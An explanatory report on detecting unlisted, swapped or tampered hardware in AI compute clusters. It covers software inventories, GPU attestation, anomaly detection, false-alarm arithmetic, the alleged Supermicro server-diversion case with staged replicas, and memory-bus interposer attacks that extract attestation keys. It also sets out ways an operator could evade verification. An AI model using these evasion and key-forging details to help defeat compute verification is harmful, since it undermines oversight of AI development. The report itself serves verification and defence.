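# Detecting unauthorised or tampered hardware in AI compute clusters from physical signals

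## What has to be checked, and what software can report

An AI compute cluster is a large group of servers, connected by fast networks, that trains AI models or runs them for users. The hardware in a cluster can differ from its records. A supplier can ship a server with an extra component, a technician can swap one board for another, and a company under inspection can run machines that it left off its list. Software on the servers detects some of these discrepancies. Physical measurements might detect more, because every working computer draws current, emits radio-frequency energy and has an electrical impedance (opposition to alternating current), regardless of what its software reports. Researchers have used these physical-layer signals to tell apart chips of the same model, find parts added to circuit boards and infer what kind of work a chip is doing. Their experiments covered single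 chips, boards, servers and rooms, but no published experiment appears to have searched a complete, live AI cluster for unlisted machines.

### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, do the heavy arithmetic, and most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs). In the GB300 NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA designs for AI work, each server is a flat tray with four GPUs, two general-purpose processors, network cards, storage drives and a data processing unit (a network card with its own processor and operating system). The rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine more trays that contain only the switches linking the GPUs to one another. Eight power shelves supply the rack, and NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* puts its full load at up to 142 kW.

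Racks combine into pods of up to 1,152 GPUs. The layout in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* allows up to 64 pods, or about 74,000 GPUs, plus a separate pod for storage, control servers and computers without GPUs. It has four networks: one between GPUs inside each rack, one between racks, one to storage and the outside, and one for management. The management network leads to the baseboard management controllers, which are small separate computers on the server boards. Administrators use them to read sensors and switch a server on or off, even when its main operating system is down. In the GB200 rack, the predecessor of the GB300, NVIDIA connects every controller to a switch at the top of the rack.

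A facility described by its GPU count also contains many other processors, several in every tray, and someone could replace or add to any of them.

### Operators, verifiers and four questions

The operator runs the cluster and may have a reason to hide or alter machines. The verifier checks the operator's claims without trusting the operator, and may be a company whose servers stand in someone else's building, a customer, an inspector, or a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls these parties the Prover and the Verifier, where governments want to check one another's large-scale AI work. It divides the search for hidden work into accounting for everything that runs in known data centres and finding undeclared ones. The measurements covered here apply mostly to known data centres.

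A verifier with a list of machines can ask whether every listed machine is present, whether each is the same unit as before rather than another of the same model, whether anyone has altered any of them, and whether anything is present that isn't on the list.

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An operator who moves a listed server to another site may leave a decoy in its place so that the rack looks full. Swapping a server for another of the same model leaves every count correct. Alteration is subtler still. *SFPF* (2026), a study of radio measurements on wireless devices, assumes an attacker who replaces a device's antenna or radio circuitry but leaves its credentials and software unchanged, so that it still passes ordinary authentication. An undeclared machine is in the building but not on the list, so the verifier has no record to start from. Finding one requires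 either a measurement that covers the whole space or a total, such as power, that can be compared with what the listed machines should use.

The table lists what each kind of check could establish at best. A fingerprint here means a measurement that is stable for one device and differs between devices, even those of the same model.

| Kind of check | Every listed machine present? | Same unit as before? | Altered? | Anything unlisted? |
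|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and readings from software on the machines | Something sends data under each name | By serial number, which software can misstate | Rarely | No |
| Network scan | Something replies at each address | No | No | Only on the networks scanned |
| Attestation (a signed statement by a chip) | The chip is running somewhere | Yes, for that chip | Its firmware and settings | No |
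| Fingerprint of one device | Yes, if the verifier measures it in place | Yes | If the change shifts the measured property | No |
| Comparison of a board with a known-good one | Only the board on the bench | No | If the change is large enough to measure | No |
| Radio reference for a server's interior or a room | A missing machine may show as a change | Uncertain | Possibly | Possibly |
| Power meter on the facility | A missing load may show, unless a decoy draws the same power | No | No | If it draws enough power |

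### Inventories and readings

An inventory begins with an agent, a small program that an administrator installs on each server. One recent example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA made generally available on 13 May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). NVIDIA says that once a server enrols, the agent sends a description of the server and a stream of readings to a cloud service, which shows the whole fleet on one screen. The service is opt-in and customers install the agent themselves, so the inventory lists only the servers on which someone chose to install it.

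Network discovery does not need an agent on the machines it finds. *BOD 23-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires federal civilian agencies to search their networks regularly for machines they have lost track of, and it describes the two usual methods. In the first, a scanner tries to contact every address in a range, which is practical only on smaller networks that use the older, shorter internet addresses (IPv4). In the second, a monitor watches passing traffic for addresses it has not seen before. Either method can find an unmanaged server, but only if the server has an address on a network that the searcher can reach. The directive does not cover physically isolated systems.

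Telemetry is the stream of readings a machine reports about itself, such as utilisation, temperature, power and errors. Some readings come from inside the server through the GPU's driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. Others come from the management controller, which sends them over its own network without help from the operating system. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a university cluster where the controllers report processor and air temperatures, fan speeds and total power every second, and power strips in the racks separately measure the draw at each outlet.

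The second route still works if the operating system crashes or is compromised, but the operator still controls it. The operator administers the management controllers, can change their firmware, and owns the network that carries the data. The same is true of a newer arrangement in which the data processing unit inspects the server's memory from outside the operating system. NVIDIA, the vendor, claims that attackers who control the server cannot tamper with this monitor, but the claim does not address what the people who install and configure the monitor could do. They could also leave it out of a machine.

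### How a chip signs for itself

Attestation is harder to fake than telemetry because it depends on a key that the operator should never see. NVIDIA describes it as the cryptographic verification of claims about hardware and software. NVIDIA publishes no full specification of how its GPUs do this, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for one model, the H100, from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. The process works roughly as follows.

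During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that GPU, nobody can change it, and only a security processor on the chip can access it. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware, then combines the identity key with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair for signing reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the new pair, and three more certificates lead from the GPU's identity up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

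Verification software then fetches this chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. If these checks pass, it requests the report, which has 64 records, including cryptographic hashes (short digests that change if the data changes) of firmware and configuration. The software verifies the report's signature, downloads NVIDIA's list of permitted values for that driver and firmware version, and compares the records with the list. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

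A nonce, a random number used only once, stops an operator from replaying an old report. A developer's outline of the process on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, starts with generating one. The verifier sends the nonce as a challenge, and a response prepared earlier will not match it.

NVIDIA lists management controllers as parts that can also do this, using a separate security chip that signs for the firmware image the controller runs. Fleet Intelligence runs the GPU checks daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports these checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the service monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100, in other ways.

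A valid report is strong evidence that a particular chip exists, is running, and has approved firmware, but much weaker evidence about the machine around it. The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so it does not record a device soldered to the motherboard. Attackers have obtained valid reports from servers with hardware added to the memory bus. The report also doesn't give a location, so a listed GPU could sign its daily report from another building. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) criticises vendor attestation for this omission and for depending on the vendor's own hierarchy of keys.

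Intel, whose attestation service works with NVIDIA's, notes that the GPU driver on the host server supplies the attestation report. An operator who controls that server cannot forge the report's signature as long as the key stays secret, but can withhold the report and blame a fault. Gu and colleagues list denial of service among the attacks the design does not try to prevent.

A software inventory will miss a server that the operator plugs into the same power feed and connects to nothing else, or only to a private cable. The server has no agent installed and no address on the networks that the verifier scans, and the verifier does not know to send it a challenge. Better agents and stronger signatures do not help, because agents, network scans and challenges all need a message from the machine.

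### Monitoring that looks for faults

Operators already run software that detects anomalies, and it might also help find unauthorised or tampered hardware. One current system, INSIGHT-HPC, combines readings from management controllers, power strips and the job scheduler (the program that assigns work to servers). It looks for behaviour that is unusual for that server, unusual for that type of job, or physically implausible. Kadel and colleagues evaluated it using 79 days of data from 118 servers, eight of them with GPUs. They tested it on the final twelve days, which included 29 failures recorded by the cluster's operators and 140 faults that the researchers had added to the data. At its main setting, 91% of its alerts matched one of these failures or faults, and it caught about 80% of them.

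Those figures are respectable for failing fans, overheating and silent sensors, but no category of test event covered a swapped or added machine, and the design makes one easy to mistake for a fault. One of its rules compares the power a rack draws at the strip with the total its servers report. An unlisted computer on that strip would create a gap between the two. Kadel and colleagues read such a gap as typically a drifting sensor or a reporting failure, which is sensible only if nobody is trying to hide hardware.

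Other design choices have the same effect. The system recomputes its statistics from scratch after recorded maintenance because servers often run a little warmer or cooler afterwards, but maintenance is also when somebody would change a part. It corrects its power model for each server, partly to avoid false alarms from hardware revisions. It ranks new deviations above persistent ones, so a device that draws a steady 50 W for months would tend to drop down the list. Any alert goes to the operator. A verifier could reuse much of the calculation, but would need sensors outside the operator's control and different criteria for which deviations are innocent.

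### From a measurement to an alarm

In a signal check, the verifier first records a reference, meaning measurements of hardware or work that both sides accept. Later the verifier measures again and computes a distance between the new measurement and the reference. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the check flags the new measurement. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent measurements that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

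*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) follows this pattern, but checks what the GPU is doing rather than which GPU it is. The reference is a set of supply-current recordings of permitted work. The distance comes from a one-class model, an anomaly detector that is trained only on accepted examples and scores how much a new one differs from them. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in separate recordings of permitted work scored above it. The check assumes that the verifier owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it, and without that assumption the results would mean little.

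Repeated measurements of one server differ slightly because of noise, temperature, or small changes in probe position. This variation is the distance within a device. Measurements of two servers of the same model also differ because of small manufacturing variations, and this difference is the distance between devices. To tell whether a server is the same unit as before, the verifier needs the distance between devices to be clearly larger than the distance within one, even for the most similar pair of servers.

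A large cluster can contain many servers that look alike even when the average chance of a match is low. Among 10,000 servers there are about 50 million pairs, so if two random servers have a one-in-a-million chance of looking alike, about 50 pairs will. A deliberate swap is harder to detect than a random one because the operator can choose the substitute. If each spare has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing for the original, an operator with 1,000 spares has a 63% chance of having at least one that passes.

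Variation between devices makes alteration harder to detect. Suppose repeated measurements of one board differ by about 1 unit, different boards of the same model differ by about 5, and an added component shifts the measurement by 3. The component stands out when the board is compared with an earlier record of itself, but not when it is compared with a known-good board of the same model, because the shift is smaller than the ordinary variation between boards. To catch it, the verifier needs a record of that same board from before anyone could tamper with it, which is hard to get for hardware that has already passed through a factory, a shipper and an installer.

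A fault-detection experiment shows how much it can matter to have a separate reference for each server. In *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems*, Borghesi, Libri and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network for each server of a 45-server supercomputer to reproduce that server's normal readings, and used the reproduction error as the distance from normal. When they deliberately misconfigured the processors' speed settings, the average error rose from 1.08 to 14.54. With a single network for all the servers, the same fault raised the average error from 1.01 to 6.29, less than half the increase.

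### Ten false alarms an hour

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 servers every hour, enough to fill 556 of the racks described above. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would produce about 10 false alarms an hour, or 240 a day. If opening and inspecting a server takes half an hour, five technicians would need to be working on false alarms at all times.

Now let one server be altered, and let the check catch an altered server 99% of the time. In a given hour the verifier expects 0.99 true alarms and 9.999 false ones, so the chance that any particular alarm is real is

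0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.999) ≈ 9%.

The 9% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the cluster contains an altered server. If there is only a 1% chance that it does, the expected number of true alarms falls to about 0.01 an hour, and roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. The false-alarm rate affects these results far more than the detection rate does. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the first figure at about 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real in the case with one altered server, provided the stricter threshold still detected the violation.

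Repeating the test is an easier way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the verifier acts only when the same server is flagged in two successive hours. If the errors in those hours are independent, the false-alarm rate per server drops from 0.1% to 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million. The cluster would then average 0.01 false alarms for each pair of hours, and the verifier would have a 98% chance of flagging the altered server both times. About 99% of alarms would be real, but detection would take an hour longer. Kimpson uses a similar rule, which starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

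Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the checks are independent. Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of signal and a disturbance in one is likely to appear in the next. Multiplying would therefore overstate what the rule achieves. Hourly checks do not overlap, but the same cause can affect all of them. A server may stand in a warm corner, have a slightly loose connector, or have received a legitimate replacement fan since the verifier recorded the reference. Its measurement is then off by the same amount every hour.

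If each measurement contains a random error that changes each time, with variance σ², and an error that is fixed for each server, with variance β², the average of n measurements from one server has error variance β² + σ²/n. When the random error has a standard deviation of 3 units and the fixed error 1, a single measurement is typically off by about 3.2 units, the average of a hundred by about 1.04, and the average of ten thousand still by about 1.

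If the ten false alarms come from the same ten servers every hour, requiring two flags in a row removes none of them, and the chance that an alarm is real stays near 9% however long the verifier waits. If only one server has a persistent error and the other false alarms are random, requiring two flags leaves about one false alarm beside the true one, so the chance rises to about half. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.1% in both cases, so to tell them apart the verifier needs to know how errors are distributed across servers and over weeks, which a test on one device in one afternoon cannot show.

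A verifier can clear a persistent false alarm by inspecting the server and recording a new reference for it. *SFPF* requires a new reference, or enrolment, for an authorised hardware change and treats any other departure from the enrolled state as an anomaly. But a new reference records whatever is in the server at that moment. If the operator can request one after each repair and nobody from the verifier's side inspects the server first, later checks will compare an altered server against a reference taken after the alteration.

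## Replica servers, implants and hidden computers in the field

A criminal case in New York involves thousands of decoy servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American AI server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted NVIDIA GPUs to China without a licence. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

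*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To hide the diversion, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers.

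### Two inspections and a hair dryer

Supermicro's compliance staff, who check that customers obey export rules, audited Company-1 in August 2025. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the staged servers to one of the auditors. Prosecutors say this auditor was off-site at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, according to Scannell (2026) in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

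In December 2025 the US Commerce Department made its own visit, a post-shipment verification meant to confirm that exported goods are still with the declared buyer. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared by unboxing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the replicas into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

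In both inspections, the inspectors seem to have relied on a server's appearance and a sticker to confirm that it was present, and anyone can move a sticker to another box. The software checks described earlier would not have helped while the servers stayed packed, because they all need the machine to be switched on.

### How the case came to light

Supermicro had doubts about Company-1 long before the December visit. Its sales to the company reached nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and the rapid increase led it to carry out an audit and pause shipments that October. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon resumed. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) takes this account from the indictment. Prosecutors say the group diverted at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

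Several days after the August audit, the Commerce Department asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, so officials were already suspicious when they inspected the warehouse in December. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not explain in its announcement what first alerted officials, or whether the replicas fooled the officer who saw them. Nothing public suggests that anyone found the replicas by measuring a server. The known warning signs were commercial, and the most detailed evidence about the replicas is camera footage of people handling them.

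Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Accounts of Chang's status conflict. Prosecutors called him a fugitive in March, Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, and Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang, who are still presumed innocent.

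Supermicro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive.

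### What switching one on would have shown

None of these accounts describes an inspector plugging in a server, so what follows is inference.

A power meter on the warehouse could not have distinguished the replicas from genuine servers, because genuine servers in boxes draw no power either. The inspector would have had to unpack a server, connect it to a suitable supply and measure the current. The NVIDIA rack described earlier draws 142 kW at full load, which is roughly 8 kW per tray when divided among its 18 trays. The diverted servers were different models, but any server full of modern GPUs draws kilowatts when it is busy, and a non-working replica draws little or nothing. The gap is so large that the inspector would not need an earlier recording of that server or a carefully chosen threshold.

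Nor would the inspector have to test them all. If a fraction *f* of a large stock consists of replicas, and the inspector picks *n* servers at random, the chance of finding at least one replica is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If every server in the warehouse is a replica, checking one is enough to find a replica. If one in ten is a replica, checking 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. At an hour per server, that is about a week's work for one technician. If only one in a hundred is a replica, the number rises to 459. These figures assume that the inspector chooses which servers to check. An operator who chooses them, or who sends photographs of them, can keep a few genuine servers to show the inspector.

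Power draw alone is also easy to imitate, because an electric heater inside the case would use several kilowatts and costs almost nothing compared with a GPU server. A test under load is harder to pass. The inspector gives the server a large calculation with unpredictable inputs, times it, and checks the answer. The inspector would have to disconnect the server first, because a hidden network link could bring in the answer from a real server elsewhere. To pass, the operator would need hardware in the box about as fast as the hardware on the list, which would remove most of the profit from selling the originals.

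An operator with a single working server could still cheat by moving it from box to box between tests and relabelling it each time. Where the GPUs support attestation, it would expose this, because the same chip keys would appear under several serial numbers. If an inspector is standing beside a disconnected server, a valid attestation report is also good evidence that the chip is in the room.

The alleged false leases suggest a check that needs no access to the warehouse. If each server cost $400,000 and drew 10 kW, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need about 63 MW to run together, before cooling. A site with that much power needs a large grid connection. The electricity supplier has its own record of that connection, so an inspector could ask the supplier to confirm it instead of relying on the customer's lease. The check fails if the customer says the servers are in storage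 until a building is ready, but that excuse becomes less plausible as months pass and orders continue.

### Servers that work, in the wrong condition or the wrong place

A replica is the easiest kind of false server to expose because it does not compute. An implant, a component that someone secretly adds to a genuine board to copy or change data, is harder to detect because the server still starts, finishes its calculations on time and draws almost the same power as it would without the implant. If the implant uses 1 W in a server that uses 8 kW, it adds about 0.01% to the total, while a meter accurate to 1% can be wrong by 80 W. The GPUs would also still sign valid reports. To find the implant, an inspector would have to examine the board itself or measure something that responds more strongly to a small added part than total power does.

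An inspector who exposes the replicas learns that the real servers have been diverted, but not where they are. If they are running in another building, they are undeclared machines there, drawing power and giving off heat. Electricity companies can use both signals to look for hidden computers that mine cryptocurrency on stolen electricity.

The basic calculation compares the electricity delivered to a neighbourhood with the total recorded by its customers' meters. If a transformer delivers 500 kW, the meters add up to 440 kW and the cables normally lose 25 kW, the remaining 35 kW is unexplained. Mining machines run day and night, so the gap persists overnight. A thermal camera can then narrow the search, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Neither signal identifies a computer, because other kinds of electricity theft leave the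 same gap and a bakery can be as warm as a room full of mining machines, so somebody still has to go inside to check.

Detecting servers by their power use and heat works best where nobody expects computers. A 35 kW load is conspicuous in a house or an empty shop, and an electricity company might notice it. The same load could be much harder to find in a data centre. In the hypothetical 63 MW facility, it would be less than 0.06% of the total, and the building would be expected to look hot on a thermal camera.

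### Who gets caught

Smuggling cases are also poor evidence of how well inspections work. On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager, over the export of servers containing B300 GPUs, in a case separate from the one in New York. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China and that an attempt to send 56 more failed. These numbers cover only people whom prosecutors eventually charged and leave out any servers moved by undetected groups, so the share that failed to reach China (56 of 130, or 43%) is not a reliable estimate of how many smuggled servers the controls stop.

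According to the prosecutors' document in the same case, purchases of more than eight high-end AI servers require company staff to visit the customer. One route in the case, through Japan and Hong Kong, carried exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, and the Associated Press does not report that the group chose the number to avoid a visit. But a buyer who knows the limit can avoid the visit by keeping each order to eight servers or fewer.

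Clean results have a similar problem. In 2024 an internal investigation at Supermicro reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone there had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut notes that the smuggling was already under way by then, according to the prosecutors' timeline. The 11 transactions may have had nothing to do with Company-1, so the reviewers may have judged each of them correctly. But until the indictment, the review would have counted in the company's favour.

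Known cases alone do not show how many diversions occur. Ten known diversions would mean a true total of about 11 if investigators catch nine in ten, but 100 if they catch one in ten. A rise in known cases can mean more smuggling or more investigation. By Bloomberg's count, a separate scheme through Thailand that became public in March 2026 was the US government's fifth chip-diversion case since August 2025.

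The known cases probably also lean towards schemes that were large, long-running and careless, with many participants who could be filmed or questioned. A verifier could better estimate the detection rate by planting a known number of replicas among genuine servers, without telling the inspectors which are which, and counting how many they find. The estimate would cover only the kinds of replica that the verifier thought to build.

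## Servers that pass attestation with hardware added to the memory bus

Researchers have built implants that a reading of total power would probably miss and that still let a server produce valid attestation reports. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven with British partners and another at Georgia Tech and Purdue University fitted small circuits between the memory modules and main boards of servers. Their three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exposed data that the processors should have kept secret, including keys for signing attestation reports.

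### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

The attacks target general-purpose processors, not GPUs. Intel and AMD sell server processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected mode meant to keep a program's data secret even from whoever runs the server. Intel's SGX version protects a single program, and its TDX version protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). AMD's version is SEV-SNP. The protected mode can also produce attestations of the code it runs (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

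Main memory sits outside the processor, on modules that plug into slots on the board. The memory bus is the wiring between the processor and these modules, and the processor encrypts protected data before sending it over the bus. An interposer is a small circuit that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or redirect the signals.

If the processor writes the value *P* to address *a* using the key *K*, the bus carries the ciphertext

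*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*).

Nothing else enters the calculation, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt *C* directly but can see when it recurs. If the data has only a few possible values, the watcher can match each ciphertext to its value and use the resulting dictionary to read later traffic. WireTap and TEE.fail use such a dictionary. Battering RAM instead interferes with the bus, making two addresses lead to the same place in memory so that the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address.

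Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided the repetition by changing an input on every write. Intel dropped that protection from its server processors as the memory they could encrypt grew from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of TEE.fail by the researchers who built it.

### Three attacks, all cheap

Bus snooping used to be expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses on the bus to learn what protected programs were doing (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues estimate that the equipment for that attack cost about $170,000. They built their own for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM module costs less than €50, and SecurityWeek reports that it worked against both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

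The attacks are also quick. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The table also draws on the processor lists in Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
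|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors affected | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Physical access | Someone must install an interposer in the server | Same | Same |
| What the attackers obtained | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX | A key that signs SGX reports | On Intel, a key that certifies SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, signing keys from software in a protected virtual machine |

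The AMD result in the last column is narrower than the Intel one. Chuang and colleagues took keys from a program running inside AMD's protected mode, but their poster does not report extracting the key that AMD processors use for attestation. All three attacks used Intel or AMD processors with plug-in memory modules, so the results may not apply to AI servers with other processors or soldered memory.

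### A valid signature from the wrong machine

A signed report identifies a processor only if the signing key exists nowhere else. If an attacker copies the key, an ordinary laptop can sign reports that the verifier's software will accept as the processor's.

Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel processor whose status was "UpToDate", the highest level of trust in Intel's system. They could then sign reports with any contents for software that was running without any protection. According to the Ritual employee's post, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level.

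The attacker can then remove the interposer and keep using the key, which is just a number. An inspector who opened the server a week later would find only ordinary memory modules and slots.

The operator would have to extract a separate key for each server it wanted to fake. Every Intel report of this type includes an identifier for the processor, so a verifier with a list of identifiers would notice if a thousand servers used the same one. At 15 minutes per key, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours. Five technicians working 40 hours a week could finish in about three months, with about $5,000 of equipment between them. These figures extrapolate from a laboratory attack, and real servers might take longer to open and reassemble, but the labour would cost very little compared with the servers.

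Resetting a processor's SGX identity gives it a new identifier. A verifier could require a supervised reset, then accept only the new identifier and reject reports signed under the old identity. But the operator could extract the new key as soon as the verifier left.

### What the researchers did with NVIDIA's reports

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They did not break NVIDIA's signatures, and they do not describe taking a key from a GPU or forging a GPU's report.

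The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX, with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any trusted execution environment.

A GPU's attestation report covers only the GPU, so a customer needs other evidence that the GPU is part of the server presenting the report. With dstack, that evidence came from the processor's attestation, which the researchers could now forge. A fresh nonce alone would not reveal that the GPU is in a different machine, because an attacker can forward the nonce to that GPU to sign.

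The attack is less of a problem for a verifier who is counting GPUs, because each listed GPU must still exist, be switched on and be available to the operator. The replicas in the New York case could not have passed attestation in place of GPUs controlled by a buyer in another country, unless the buyer cooperated. But an operator could have its own GPUs sign from a second site and forge the processor reports that seem to place them in the declared racks.

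### When the adversary owns the building

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws to fix. After TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, meaning that it never claimed to protect against them. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported DDRop, another attack on TDX and SEV-SNP.

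The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric locks and round-the-clock surveillance at Google's data centres, where a stranger would struggle to reach a server. A data-centre employee could reach and open one but would risk being seen, and the provider could lose business if customers found out.

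Guards don't protect a verifier who distrusts the operator, because they work for the operator. The operator's staff can open any server and take as long as they need. Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the operating system for their attack. That requirement might stop an outside thief, but the operator controls the operating system and can make the change as part of routine administration.

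Some blockchain networks have already faced a version of this problem, because they let strangers contribute servers and relied on attestation to check that those servers could be trusted. The WireTap team used a forged attestation report to join the test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls on who could join beyond a valid report or added them.

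Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check where a processor is, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Some schemes for this depend on the operator. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, for example, lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, which doesn't help if the operator is the suspect. In Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain networks, human witnesses confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. A verifier could send its own witnesses, but they would have to check processors one by one and would learn only where the hardware was that day.

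An attacker may be able to tamper with memory without adding hardware. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker with access to a data processing unit could alter an AI model's weights in memory and change its answers. Scripps News reports that the attacker generally needs network access to that unit or a management controller, and that certain security settings must be off. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack.

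### Finding an interposer by its echo

An interposer does change the memory bus physically, and a technique called time-domain reflectometry can detect changes of that kind. It works by sending a voltage pulse down a wire and recording what comes back. Where the impedance changes from *Z*₁ to *Z*₂, part of the pulse reflects, in the proportion

(*Z*₂ − *Z*₁) ÷ (*Z*₂ + *Z*₁).

An impedance step from 50 to 55 ohms reflects about 4.8% of a pulse's voltage. Because the pulse travels to the step and back, the distance to the step is half the echo's delay multiplied by the signal's speed, which is about 15 cm per nanosecond on a circuit board. If an interposer lengthened the path to a memory module by 2 cm, the module's echo would arrive about 0.27 nanoseconds late, and the interposer's own connectors would probably add new echoes before it.

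Even an untouched wire produces weak echoes, because its width and the material around it vary slightly along its length. In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, Xu, Mauldin and colleagues use this pattern as a fingerprint of the wire. Their system, DIVOT, records the pattern when someone first pairs a processor with its memory, then keeps comparing it with new measurements. A poor overall match suggests a different wire, while a large difference at one point suggests tampering there.

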